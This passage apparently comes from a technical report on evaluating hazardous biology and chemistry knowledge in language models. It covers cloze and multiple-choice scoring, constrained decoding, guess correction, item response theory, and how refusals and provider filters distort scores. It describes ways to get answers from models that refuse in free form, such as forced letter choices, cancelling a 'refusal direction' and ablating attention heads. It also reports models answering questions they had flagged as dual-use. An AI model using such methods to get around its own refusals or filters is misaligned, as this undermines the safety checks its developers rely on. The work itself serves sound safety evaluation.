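Cloze scoring suits models that haven't been trained to follow instructions, such as those O'Brien and colleagues built, because they only need to continue a text. But it doesn't work for questions that make sense only when the options are shown, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. Removing these reduced the biology questions in WMDP from 1,273 to 1,076. The method also scores only the wording on the list. A model that would have written "CO2" may give a low probability to "carbon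 dioxide", despite having learned the answer.

The two formats can lead to different conclusions about the same model. When O'Brien and colleagues removed the relevant biology from their training text, the models scored at chance on the cloze questions but above chance on multiple choice. A model may recognise an answer it couldn't have produced, or pick up hints from the options. A cloze score at chance is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance if the multiple-choice score is well above 25%.

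### Blocking every other token

Constrained decoding applies the restriction while the model is writing. At each step, software sets the probability of every token that would lead off the list to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the new probability of a permitted token as

p_C(s_t) = p(s_t) / Z_t

where Z_t is the total probability of all permitted tokens at step t. If every answer is a single token, this is the same division as before, and 1 − Z_1 is the outside share.

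Many providers offer a version of this called structured output. The customer supplies a schema, which describes the fields and values that the reply may contain. An evaluator can define a field named "answer" that accepts only the four gases. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the interfaces for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast supported this only for JSON. Such a feature may return the answer without Z_t, in which case the evaluator can also ask the questions without the schema and report how often the model declines.

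When answers have more than one token, blocking unlisted tokens at each step can change which answer is most likely. Suppose the list contains "nitrogen", "carbon dioxide" and "carbon monoxide", and each word is one token. The model gives "nitrogen" a probability of 0.03 and "carbon" 0.04. After "carbon", it gives "dioxide" 0.5, "monoxide" 0.1, and the remaining 0.4 to words that aren't on the list. Blocking those words makes "carbon dioxide" the most likely answer, although without blocking its probability is 0.02, lower than the 0.03 for "nitrogen".

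| Answer | Probability of the whole answer | Share after dividing over whole answers | Share after blocking at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 0.030 | 0.556 | 0.429 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.020 | 0.370 | 0.476 |
| Carbon monoxide | 0.004 | 0.074 | 0.095 |

The blocking software allows "carbon" without checking how much of its probability leads to a permitted answer, then divides the missing 0.4 between "dioxide" and "monoxide". Here that favours the right answer, but it could as easily favour a wrong one. Lee and colleagues note that an exact correction is infeasible for complicated formats because there are too many possible outputs to score. A test with a few dozen permitted answers avoids this problem because the evaluator can score every answer in full or give each one a single-token code.

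*JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a study of structured-output software, makes a similar point about the text itself. Blocking invalid tokens can make the output worse, though in principle it shouldn't. If a model is about to put a comma in a number and the comma is blocked, it may write a wrong number, such as "890000".

Nguyen and colleagues prove that blocking can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the correct answer is on the list and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. A chance of p becomes p/Z, where Z is the product of the Z_t along the correct answer and is at most 1. In the yeast example, the chance rises from 0.04 to 0.40.

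Restricting answers to a fixed list can raise a model's score, which helps someone building a product, but it doesn't add to the model's knowledge. A model with no relevant knowledge that never picks a letter would go from 0 to 25% if it were made to choose evenly among four options. Lee and colleagues saw a similar effect with SmolLM3-3B, a small model that scored 22.9% on four-option science questions in free form, which is below chance. Enforcing a format raised its score by up to 8.8 points, which they attribute to the narrower choice rather than better reasoning.

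### Longer lists, and lists with several right answers

The longer the list, the fewer questions a model can get right by guessing. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a medical test in which the model picks a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases, so a random guess is right about 2% of the time. A question with this many options is close to an open one, but a program can still mark it without a grader.

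The chance of guessing correctly is 2% only if all 49 diseases are plausible. If someone with no medical training could rule out 40 of them, a guess among the other nine would be correct 11% of the time. Long lists work best when the same list can be used for many questions. For example, the 20 standard amino acids could be the permitted answers to a series of questions about proteins.

Another approach is to let any number of options be correct and give credit only for the exact set. Five options have 2^5 − 1 = 31 possible non-empty sets, so a random choice among them is right 3.2% of the time. If the model can tell that exactly two options are correct, only 10 sets remain and a random choice is right 10% of the time.

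Under this marking, a model that judges four of the five options correctly scores the same as a model that knows nothing. Giving a fifth of a mark for each correct judgement would be more lenient, but tossing a coin for each option would then earn half the marks on average. Because the answer is a set of letters, comparing first-token probabilities no longer works. The evaluator has to ask about each option separately, or use constrained decoding with every permitted set on the list.

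### Correcting for lucky guesses

To compare tests with different chance levels, evaluators can rescale accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect paper gives 1. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance c of being right each time. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the guess-corrected score:

k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

With n questions, its standard error is

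√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n) / (1 − c)

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, gave 12 commercial models 3,773 four-option questions on biology and chemistry, most of them about ordinary science. In chemistry, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 44.0% right and GPT-5.5 got 79.5%. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 0.25 and 0.73. GPT-5.5's raw score is less than twice GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but its corrected score is nearly three times as high. Jin and colleagues build the same 25% floor into item response theory, a statistical model that also accounts for how hard each question is, instead of using this formula.

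Dividing by 1 − c also magnifies the error. For a model that knows 60% of the answers and is tested on 200 questions, the standard error of the corrected score is about 4.3 points with four options and about 3.5 points with 49. A four-option test would need roughly 300 questions to reach 3.5 points.

The formula assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among all the options, but real models often have partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, but never choose between the other two, gets 50% right and a corrected score of 0.33, although it doesn't fully know any of the answers. The score can also be negative. A model that gets 44 of 200 four-option questions right scores −0.04, which could easily happen by chance. Publishing a negative score is better than rounding it up to zero, because rounding makes the average over several models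 too high.

### One model, 200 questions

In a hypothetical example, suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 open-ended questions. The model refuses 120 and answers 80, and a grader marks 60 of those answers as correct. The evaluator then asks the same 200 questions with four options each, and the model gets 140 right. These results give very different estimates of what the model knows, depending on how the evaluator calculates them.

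| Form | Calculation | Result | What the result assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 60 / 200 | 30% | The model knows none of the answers it refused to give |
| Open | 60 / 80 | 75% | It knows the refused questions as well as the others |
| Open | 60 / 200 to 180 / 200 | 30% to 90% | Nothing about the refused questions |
| Four options | 140 / 200 | 70% | Choosing the right option counts as knowing the answer |
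| Four options | (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 | 60% | The model knows the answer outright or guesses evenly |

The first figure is a fair measure of how many correct answers an ordinary user would get, but it is only a minimum for what the model knows. The second leaves out the refused questions, which are likely to be the more hazardous ones, so the 80 that remain may be a less hazardous and unrepresentative sample.

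The range from 30% to 90% is the only open-form result that doesn't depend on a guess about the refused questions. Its width, 60 percentage points, equals the share of questions refused. Asking 2,000 questions instead of 200 wouldn't narrow it if the model kept refusing at the same rate. All three open-form figures also depend on the grader marking answers correctly.

The four-option test replaces that wide range with an estimate of 60%, with a standard error of 4.3 points and a 95% interval from about 52% to 68%. This estimate depends on an assumption about guessing. It also uses a weaker sense of "knowing", because picking an answer from a list is easier than producing it. Jin and colleagues therefore treat their four-option scores as an upper bound on what a model could recall without help.

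The 60% and the 75% from the open form can both be correct, because the open-form score leaves out the questions the model refused. An evaluator can check this by splitting the four-option results by whether the model answered or refused each question in open form. Suppose it got 65 right of the 80 questions it had answered, and 75 right of the 120 it had refused. After correction for guessing, that is 75% of the first group and 50% of the second. The two tests then agree on the questions the model answered in open form, and the overall four-option score is lower because the model did worse on the ones it had refused.

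### Whether to let the model reason first

Reading the probabilities of the first token gives the model no chance to reason before answering. This is reasonable for simple recall, such as which gas yeast gives off, but less so for questions that take several steps. For those, the evaluator may prefer to let the model reason in ordinary text and restrict only the final answer.

Researchers have argued since 2024 about how much restricting a model's output lowers its accuracy. Tam and colleagues compared free replies with replies in JSON and similar formats, and found that the formats made models worse at reasoning. On school mathematics problems, requiring JSON with a fixed schema cut Llama 3 8B's score from 75% to 49%. When models had to choose from a set of categories, however, JSON often did no harm, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did considerably better with it when choosing among 49 diseases. Tam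 and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevents some mistakes in choosing among them.

The order of the fields caused part of the drop in performance. In one reasoning task, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the explanation in every JSON reply, so it answered before it started to reason.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed these results on behalf of .txt, a company that sells structured-output software and so had an interest in the outcome. According to the blog post *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, the company argued that the prompts were poor, the comparison was unfair, and Tam and colleagues should not have relied on another AI model to extract the answers. The post calls this case compelling for Llama 3 8B, but reports that rerunning the comparison with other models still showed that structured output can reduce accuracy.

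Lee and colleagues found that asking for a format in the prompt lowered scores more than enforcing it did. Across six open-weight models, the request alone lowered scores by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing the format with constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing when asked for a format.

Other work casts doubt on a large general effect. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), a causal analysis published the same year found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Nguyen and colleagues held the prompt and expected format constant and found that constrained decoding matched or beat free output in ten models. In one comparison, Qwen3-1.7B had to join the last letters of four names. A larger model then extracted the answer from Qwen's finished reasoning, and accuracy rose from 60.7% to 66.1% when the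 researchers allowed only four-letter answers. However, their tasks were mathematics and letter puzzles, and none of their models had more than 32 billion parameters.

Format restrictions may hurt small models more. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which concentrates on models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, warns of a "wrong answer, valid schema", because a restriction makes every reply look orderly, even when the model has failed at the task. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-nano scored 88.9% on competition mathematics in free form, but lost 59 points when they enforced XML, another data format. It had filled the answer field with phrases about how it would solve the problem. It did as well with JSON enforced as in free form. Evaluators would do well to try any restriction on harmless questions first, to make sure that the restriction itself isn't lowering the score.

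Multiple-choice science questions are the closest match to a test of hazardous knowledge, and the evidence on them is fairly reassuring. Lee and colleagues included GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level questions with four options each. A format changed the score by a statistically significant amount in only 7 of 48 comparisons, compared with 41 of 48 for mathematics. But 198 questions are too few to detect small losses reliably, and Qwen3-32B scored 5.9 to 7.9 points lower in all four enforced formats, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A low score from a format-restricted test could therefore be several points too low.

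Letting the model reason before the restriction applies recovers most of what it loses. In one version, the model answers freely and a second request converts the answer to the required format. This significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format that Lee and colleagues tested, and worsened 2, but it roughly doubles the amount of text to generate. Alternatively, the software can switch the restriction on once the model has finished reasoning. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group as Nguyen and colleagues, switching too early cut the reasoning short and lowered scores on school mathematics by more than 30%, but it hardly affected classification.

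Reasoning can also bring the refusal back, as it did for Claude Fable 5 on the chemistry questions set by Wang and colleagues. If a model reasons its way to "I shouldn't answer this" and the software then forces it to pick a letter, that letter may be no better than a guess. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues doesn't help here, because it takes the reasoning as given.

It makes sense to run the test twice, once with an immediate answer and once with reasoning first, and to count the questions on which the reasoning ends in a refusal. If the score with reasoning is much higher, the model is working out answers it can't simply recall. If it is lower, the evaluator should look at those refusals before concluding that the model doesn't know the answers.

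### When a filter blocks the question

All four methods act on the model's output or its choice of tokens. They don't work if a provider's filter blocks a question before it reaches the model, because the model then produces no probabilities to compare or tokens to restrict.

Jin and colleagues score an empty or unreadable reply to their four-option questions as a wrong answer, so any blocking would have lowered the score. In another part of their study, which tested refusals over conversations of several turns, three Claude Opus models returned an empty reply with no error message in 68–79% of the turns. Jin and colleagues attribute this to filtering by the provider. Those figures don't apply to the four-option questions, which are mostly about ordinary science. On the biology questions, Claude Opus 4.8 got 78.4% right, compared with 84.7% for the older Opus 4.5. The lower score could mean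 that Opus 4.8 knows less biology or that the filter blocked more of its questions, and this scoring rule can't distinguish the two.

The way blocked questions are scored can change the result substantially. Suppose, hypothetically, that a filter blocks 50 of 200 four-option questions and the model gets 120 of the other 150 right. Counting the blocked questions as wrong gives 60%, or 47% after correction for guessing. Leaving them out gives 80%, or 73% after correction. If nothing is known about how the model would have answered the blocked questions, its raw score without the filter could be anywhere from 60% to 85%.

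Jin and colleagues report bounds of this kind for their test of refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 99.6 out of 100 for resisting harmful requests if every empty reply counts as a refusal, but 23.7 if conversations in which it never produced a visible reply count as zero. The same practice would suit knowledge tests, where evaluators can record blocked questions separately, resend them later in case the fault was technical, and publish the range of possible scores. To narrow that range, they need the provider to switch off the filter for the test.

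## How far a model's knowledge and its refusals come apart

If models mostly refused questions they couldn't answer anyway, refusal rates would be a rough guide to their knowledge, and closed-answer tests would add little. Researchers can check this within one model by testing whether its knowledge is weaker on the questions it refuses than on the ones it answers. They can also test whether models with higher refusal rates tend to have less knowledge.

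### The same questions with and without options

Epifantsev and colleagues made the comparison within each of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They asked each model all 3,668 WMDP questions, both with the four answer options and in free form. For the free-form version, they reworded 830 questions that depended on the options, including 43% of the chemistry questions.

The team collected ten free-form replies to each question from Llama and eight from Qwen, then used a program to search them for typical refusal phrases. For Llama, they sorted the questions into those it never refused, those it refused one to five times, and those it refused six or more times. Qwen refused so rarely that they used only two groups, questions it never refused and questions it refused at least once.

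When given multiple-choice options, both models almost always picked one, even on questions they usually refused in free form. Llama's refusals did not indicate which answers it knew. Its accuracy was about the same in all three groups, and the correlation between refusals and correct answers was not statistically significant. In several subject areas, Llama did at least as well on the questions it usually refused as on those it never refused.

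The evidence for Qwen is weaker because it refused only 67 questions. When shown the answer options, it got 40 of them (60%) right. The 95% interval runs from about 48% to 71%, so the study could have missed a fairly large gap in either direction.

Most WMDP questions were also mild enough for both models to answer. In free form, Llama refused about 10% of the time (3,713 of 36,680 replies) and Qwen about 1% (375 of 29,344). Proxy questions leave out the most dangerous material by design, so these results may not hold for questions that nearly every model declines. The team checked the free-form replies only for refusals, so "knowing" here means picking the right option from four.

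### What happens inside the two models

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Qwen3-8B has 36. Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens, which estimates from the numbers at any layer which token the model will output.

When Llama's prompt includes the answer options, the probability of the correct letter rises steeply between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of the token that begins a refusal stays near zero throughout. When the question is free-form, the refusal token's probability rises gradually from around layer 11 to about layer 25. The pattern in Qwen is similar but later, with the correct letter's probability rising in layers 22 to 25 and the refusal token's rising from layer 16 to layer 35. In both models, the rise in the correct letter's probability looked the same for questions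 the model tended to refuse as for the others.

The team also measured how strongly each question triggers the model's internal signal for refusal. They took the numbers h at a given layer for a separate collection of prompts, averaged them over the prompts that the model refused and over those it answered, and subtracted:

r = mean(h for refused prompts) − mean(h for answered prompts)

The result, r, is called the refusal direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely the numbers for a new prompt line up with r, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The table gives the results for Llama at layer 11, where the signal is clearest.

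| Prompts | Similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless prompts, for reference | about 0.03 |
| WMDP questions that Llama usually refuses, with options | 0.035–0.038 |
| The same questions in free form | 0.11–0.12 |
| Openly harmful prompts, for reference | about 0.34 |

By this measure, a hazardous multiple-choice question hardly differs from a harmless prompt. When the team cancelled the small refusal signal that remained in the multiple-choice form, the probabilities Llama gave the answer letters barely changed, which suggests that the signal carries no information about the answer. Qwen's results tended in the same direction, but all its values were close to zero and the samples were small.

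These measurements show only a correlation. To test for causation, the team switched off attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They disabled the ten heads in Llama that contribute most to the letter probabilities, using questions that Llama usually refuses but gets right when it sees the options. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling ten random heads in the same layers had little effect.

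So picking a letter seems to hold back a refusal in Llama, but this explains only part of the effect. Refusal gained about a third of the probability that the correct letter lost, and was still unlikely at 0.05. The ten heads are in layers 24 to 31, well after the letter's probability has jumped, so the experiment doesn't test whether the early jump prevents a refusal from building up. In Qwen, the refusal did not come back at all.

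The team traced the format effect to the instruction to reply with a letter. On questions that Llama usually refused, the refusal token had a probability of about 0.5 when the prompt listed the options without that instruction and about 0.05 when it included the instruction. Two evaluators could therefore both run multiple-choice tests and count very different numbers of refusals. They should publish the instruction along with the score.

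### Do larger models decline multiple-choice questions?

Both of these models are small, and one benchmark is not enough to support a general claim. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model from Meta, gives some evidence on larger models. It reports results for four models with public weights on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. Only gpt-oss-120b, which has about 15 times as many parameters as the Llama model above, refused any questions. It refused 0.6% of those in biology and 1.7% of those in chemistry.

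Refusals this rare hardly affect the score. Counting every refused biology question as wrong would lower the 86.3% score by at most 0.6 points, which is less than its 1.9-point margin of error. The same model refused nearly half of BioTIER's risky prompts, but those prompts are more dangerous as well as free-form, so the format accounts for only part of the difference in refusal rates.

Question format seems to affect other safety tests too. Gringras (2026), whom Epifantsev and colleagues cite, found that switching identical items between multiple choice and free form changed safety scores by 5 to 20 percentage points. Those items tested topics such as social bias and truthfulness, not hazardous knowledge.

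Commercial services are less predictable. Claude Fable 5 refused some of the harmless chemistry questions set by Wang and colleagues, and a filter may have blocked some of the questions Jin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8. The closed format therefore may not remove all refusals when evaluators test leading commercial models.

### Knowledge scores beside refusal rates

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) compares knowledge and refusals across 18 models. The researchers ran three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gives 21 sets of results. They used WMDP's biology questions to measure knowledge and two sets of dangerous biology requests to measure refusals. HarmfulQA has 297 blunt requests, and SOSBench has 600 more sophisticated ones about infectious diseases. The table shows seven of the 21 sets of results,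 in per cent.

| Model | WMDP biology, correct | HarmfulQA, refused | SOSBench, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6 | 100 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 82.9 | 79.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 83.4 | 35.7 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.4 | 54.9 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2 | 42.1 | 64.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning | 86.3 | 89.9 | 67.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 87.1 | 89.9 | 95.6 |

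The most useful comparisons are between results for the same model. Turning on reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusal rate on SOSBench by 27.7 points and its knowledge score by 0.8. For Qwen3-32B, it cut the refusal rate on HarmfulQA by 43.4 points and raised the knowledge score by 0.5. Reasoning doesn't change what a model has stored, and the knowledge scores barely changed even though the refusal rates changed a lot.

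Across all 21 results, the correlation between WMDP score and SOSBench refusal rate is 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Models that know more therefore tend to refuse more, the opposite of what we would see if refusals came from ignorance. A likely reason is that the companies with the strongest models also put the most work into safety training. But the figure depends heavily on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which has the lowest knowledge score and a high refusal rate. Leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.67.

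The two refusal tests also give conflicting results. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused fewer of the blunt requests than DeepSeek-V3, but five times as many of the SOSBench requests. Whether a researcher finds that knowledge and refusal are related therefore depends on which refusal test they use.

These results show the same saturation that Ho and Berg found in WMDP. All the models beat the 60.5% scored by two human experts working without references, and 16 of the 21 results lie between 80% and 88%. When scores are this close, it helps to know which questions some models still answer correctly and others don't.

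### Putting questions and models on one scale

Item response theory, which examiners have long used for school and university tests, estimates how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is, and places both on the same scale. In the version that Jin and colleagues use, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 with four options. A model whose ability is far below the difficulty has a 25% chance of answering correctly. One whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance, halfway between guessing and certainty.

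To estimate b, the team starts from p, the share of the tested models that got the question right. If we treat p as the chance for a model with an ability of 0, the difficulty follows in a few steps:

p − 0.25 = 0.75 / (1 + e^b)

1 + e^b = 0.75 / (p − 0.25)

e^b = (1 − p) / (p − 0.25)

b = log((1 − p) / (p − 0.25))

If 70% of models answer a question correctly, its difficulty, b, is log(0.30 / 0.45), or about −0.41, which makes it a little easier than a question with a difficulty of 0. A model with an ability of 1 would have an 85% chance of answering it correctly, and a model with an ability of −1 would have a 52% chance.

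With the difficulties fixed, the software finds the θ that makes each model's pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. Easy questions carry more weight than hard ones, because a right answer to a very hard question may be luck. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, got slightly more biology questions right than Claude Opus 4 (78.4% against 78.2%) but has a slightly lower estimated ability (−0.37 against −0.29). The difference in estimated ability is smaller than the standard error, so it doesn't establish which model knows more. But a higher score with a lower estimated ability suggests that Opus 4.8 missed more of the easier questions, as it would if a filter had blocked some questions regardless of their difficulty.

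The theory also shows how much each question contributes to the precision of the estimate:

I = (P − c)² (1 − P) / ((1 − c)² P)

I is the question's information, and the standard error of θ is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of I over all questions. A question that a model has a 70% chance of getting right adds 0.154 to that sum. A question with a 99% chance adds 0.010, as does one with a 30% chance, where the model is mostly guessing. It takes about 15 questions at 99% or 30% to provide as much information as one at 70%.

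*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, applied the same method to existing benchmarks and found that many of their tasks are no longer informative. Recent improvements came mostly in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk, so an average over all the tasks would dilute those improvements.

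Difficulty estimates from a small group of models are rough. Jin and colleagues had 12 models, so one more wrong answer on a question that nine of them got right would change its difficulty from −0.69 to −0.22. At three right answers out of 12, which is what guessing would give, the formula gives no finite value, and the team substitutes a fixed high one. When they left out each model in turn, the ranking hardly changed. Within each subject, ranking the models by ability gives almost the same order as ranking them by the percentage of correct answers. The method's main benefits here are a standard error for each model and a way to spot uninformative questions.

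### Three scores for 12 models

Jin and colleagues' FUSE framework scores each model on knowledge, resistance and severity. To test resistance, the model is put under increasing pressure over several turns to give harmful help, and a second model rates how well it resisted from 0 to 100. Severity, also rated from 0 to 100, is how usable the model's answers are when it complies with requests from a separate set of 200.

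Only 304 of the 3,773 knowledge questions are specifically about hazards, and most of those are about chemistry. Scoring only these 304 keeps the models in nearly the same order but lowers accuracy by 3.8 points on average. The table shows seven of the 12 models. Its fifth column excludes conversations in which the model gave no visible reply.

| Model | All questions, % correct | Hazard questions, % correct | Resistance | Resistance, visible replies | Severity |
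|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.6 | 53.6 | 65.3 | 65.4 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.9 | 72.0 | 60.2 | 60.2 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 89.9 | 72.8 | 73.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5 | 73.7 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.6 | 79.3 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 77.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 82.2 | 75.7 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0 | 78.0 | 96.3 | 95.7 | 72.8 |

Jin and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same knowledge but differ by 29.7 points in resistance. Much of that gap comes from Opus 4's many empty replies, each of which gets a nearly perfect resistance score. Excluding the conversations with empty replies shrinks the gap to 12.6 points.

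Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which both almost always gave a visible reply, are a better example. Kimi did slightly better on the full set of questions and DeepSeek slightly better on the hazard questions, so their knowledge is about equal, but DeepSeek's resistance score is 22.5 points lower than Kimi's. GPT-3.5 Turbo is close to DeepSeek-V3 in resistance but far behind it in knowledge.

Over all 12 models, Jin and colleagues report weak to moderate rank correlations between the three scores.

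| Pair of scores | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and resistance | 0.56 | 0.02 to 0.88 |
| Knowledge and severity | 0.47 | −0.22 to 0.85 |
| Resistance and severity | 0.33 | −0.28 to 0.78 |

They take this as evidence that the scores measure different things, but they don't call them independent. The intervals are too wide to support much more, since the results from twelve models and four developers are compatible with either a strong relationship between knowledge and resistance or almost none. The individual pairs of models are more convincing, because one clear case is enough to show that two models with similar knowledge can resist very differently.

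The correlations are positive, as in the Shanghai results. More knowledgeable models tended to resist better, and models that resisted better did not give milder answers when they complied. Claude Opus 4.8 tied for the highest resistance score among the 12 models and had the highest severity score. At some companies, both knowledge and resistance rose over time. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, accuracy on the knowledge questions rose from 55.6% to 84.0% and resistance from 65.3 to 96.3.

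If a filter blocked some messages in both tests, it would lower a model's knowledge score and raise its resistance score, making the two look less closely related than they are.

Claude Opus 4's refusals may not match its knowledge. It scored higher for resistance in biology (97.0) than in chemistry (82.0), although its knowledge is stronger in chemistry relative to the other models. Its safety training may have covered the two subjects unevenly, or a filter may have screened biology more strictly and also blocked some of the biology knowledge questions. The subject with the higher ability score also had the higher resistance score in only three of the 12 models.

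The judge is another source of error. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge and compared its scores with those of three human experts on 50 conversations and 50 answers. The judge and the experts ranked these in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.78 for resistance and 0.63 for severity. But the judge rated the models as more resistant than the experts did, by 23.8 points, and their answers as more dangerous, by 18.4 points.

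For resistance, the median gap was 3.5 points in conversations that most experts judged safe and 46 points in those they judged unsafe. A resistance score in the 70s may therefore hide some serious failures. The team uses the judge's scores only to rank models, not to say how dangerous any of them is.

Even the severity ranking is doubtful. GPT-4o-mini scored answers from OpenAI's models 7.9 points above the average of five other judges, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for other developers' models. All 12 severity scores lie within 8.6 points of each other, so a bias of this size could change much of the ranking. The bias also makes the two correlations that involve severity hard to interpret.

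### Recognising a danger and answering anyway

A model may know an answer and recognise that the question is risky, yet not refuse. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that language models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and Epifantsev and colleagues build on that work.

In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds training data and evaluations, released a chemistry test called DualChem with CAISSI, the US government centre that began as the AI Safety Institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test has 600 questions that could serve good or bad ends, and Scale has run it on about 30 leading models. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%, so the test can still distinguish between strong models.

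The models' assessments of the severity of a question's dual-use risk often differed from experts' assessments. Even when a model classified a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered it. Madhu Sehwag, a research lead at Scale, told FedScoop that her team expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, and more answers when the risk was low and the benefit high, but the team did not find this pattern.

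Answering a question after flagging it is not always a mistake. Sehwag gives the example of how to synthesise a protein, which is routine work in many laboratories. The lack of a link between risk and refusal is more worrying, because it suggests that even a correct judgement of risk would have little effect on the reply. Scale produced these figures itself and keeps the questions private so that models can't learn them, which also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. The accuracy figures may understate what the models know if refusals count as wrong answers.

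In chemistry, a model may not recognise the molecule it is asked about. In SynthRefusal, Wang and colleagues record this as a separate outcome, "target not identified". Suppose a model refuses questions about 40 of 100 dangerous molecules, answers questions about 20, and fails to identify the other 40. Counting the failures as refusals would give a refusal rate of 80%, and counting them as answers would give 40%. Wang and colleagues exclude the failures, which would give 67%, but that rate covers only the 60 molecules the model recognised.

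## Building a question set that knowledge alone can answer

A four-option test measures knowledge only if a model that lacks the knowledge can score no better than chance. The question about baker's yeast fails this condition, because someone who saw only its options (oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide and helium) might well pick carbon dioxide for having the longest name and being the only one that isn't an element.

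A better list would be carbon dioxide, carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and nitrogen monoxide. The names are about the same length and each word appears twice, so the right answer no longer stands out. Removing every clue is hard, though, and a guesser might still choose the most familiar gas.

### Six checks

Evaluators can run six checks on a question set before they trust its scores.

| Check | Procedure | Sign of failure |
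|---|---|---|
| Options-only baseline | Delete the question, show a model the options alone and ask it to pick one | Accuracy clearly above chance |
| Longest-answer rule | Pick the longest option every time, without using a model | Accuracy clearly above chance |
| Shuffled option order | Ask each question several times with the options in different positions | The model's answer changes when the positions change |
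| Review of the answer key | Ask experts to answer without seeing the key, then discuss each disagreement | Experts reject the official answer or can defend another one |
| Test for leaked items | Take away the information needed to choose, or compare scores on published and unpublished questions | The model still finds the right letter, or does much better on the published questions |
| Room at the top | Compare the best scores with the maximum and with each other | The leading models are close to the maximum, or too close together to rank |

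If B were the right answer to 35% of four-option questions, a model could score 35% by always choosing B, rather than the 25% expected from random guessing. Evaluators should therefore compare a model's score when it sees only the answer options with the score for always choosing the most common correct letter.

The shuffling check works best if the evaluator rotates the options so that each one appears once in every position. A model that always picks C then scores exactly 25%. The evaluator can also count the questions a model gets right in all four rotations, which random guessing would achieve on average for only one question in 256. Options that refer to others by letter need rewording first. For example, WMDP's biology questions include "Both A and C", which changes meaning when the other options move.

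Mistakes in the answer key limit how high a model can score through knowledge alone. If the key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a model that knows everything scores about 95%, and a model that scores 99% has probably seen the key. Strong models can help find the mistakes. If several unrelated models choose the same "wrong" answer, an expert should recheck the question.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tests for leaked items with three prompts. One repeats the right answer in all four positions, another leaves the four options blank, and the third omits them. None of the prompts indicates which letter is correct, so a model can reliably find it only if it has memorised the original item. Across four models and three general benchmarks, only one result was above the baseline, and only slightly. But the method would miss a model that had learned the items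 with their options in a different order.

Unpublished questions avoid that problem, but only a large set can reveal a small leak. WMDP's private biology set has only 122 questions, compared with 1,273 public ones. If a model scores around 80% on both sets, the 95% margin for the difference between its two scores is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1273 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 122) ≈ 0.07

so a leak that raised the public score by five points could easily go unnoticed. A larger gap wouldn't prove a leak either, because the private questions are the more sensitive ones and may also be harder.

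### The audit of WMDP's biology questions

In the August 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions right. Question writers often give the right answer more detail than the wrong ones to make sure it is strictly correct.

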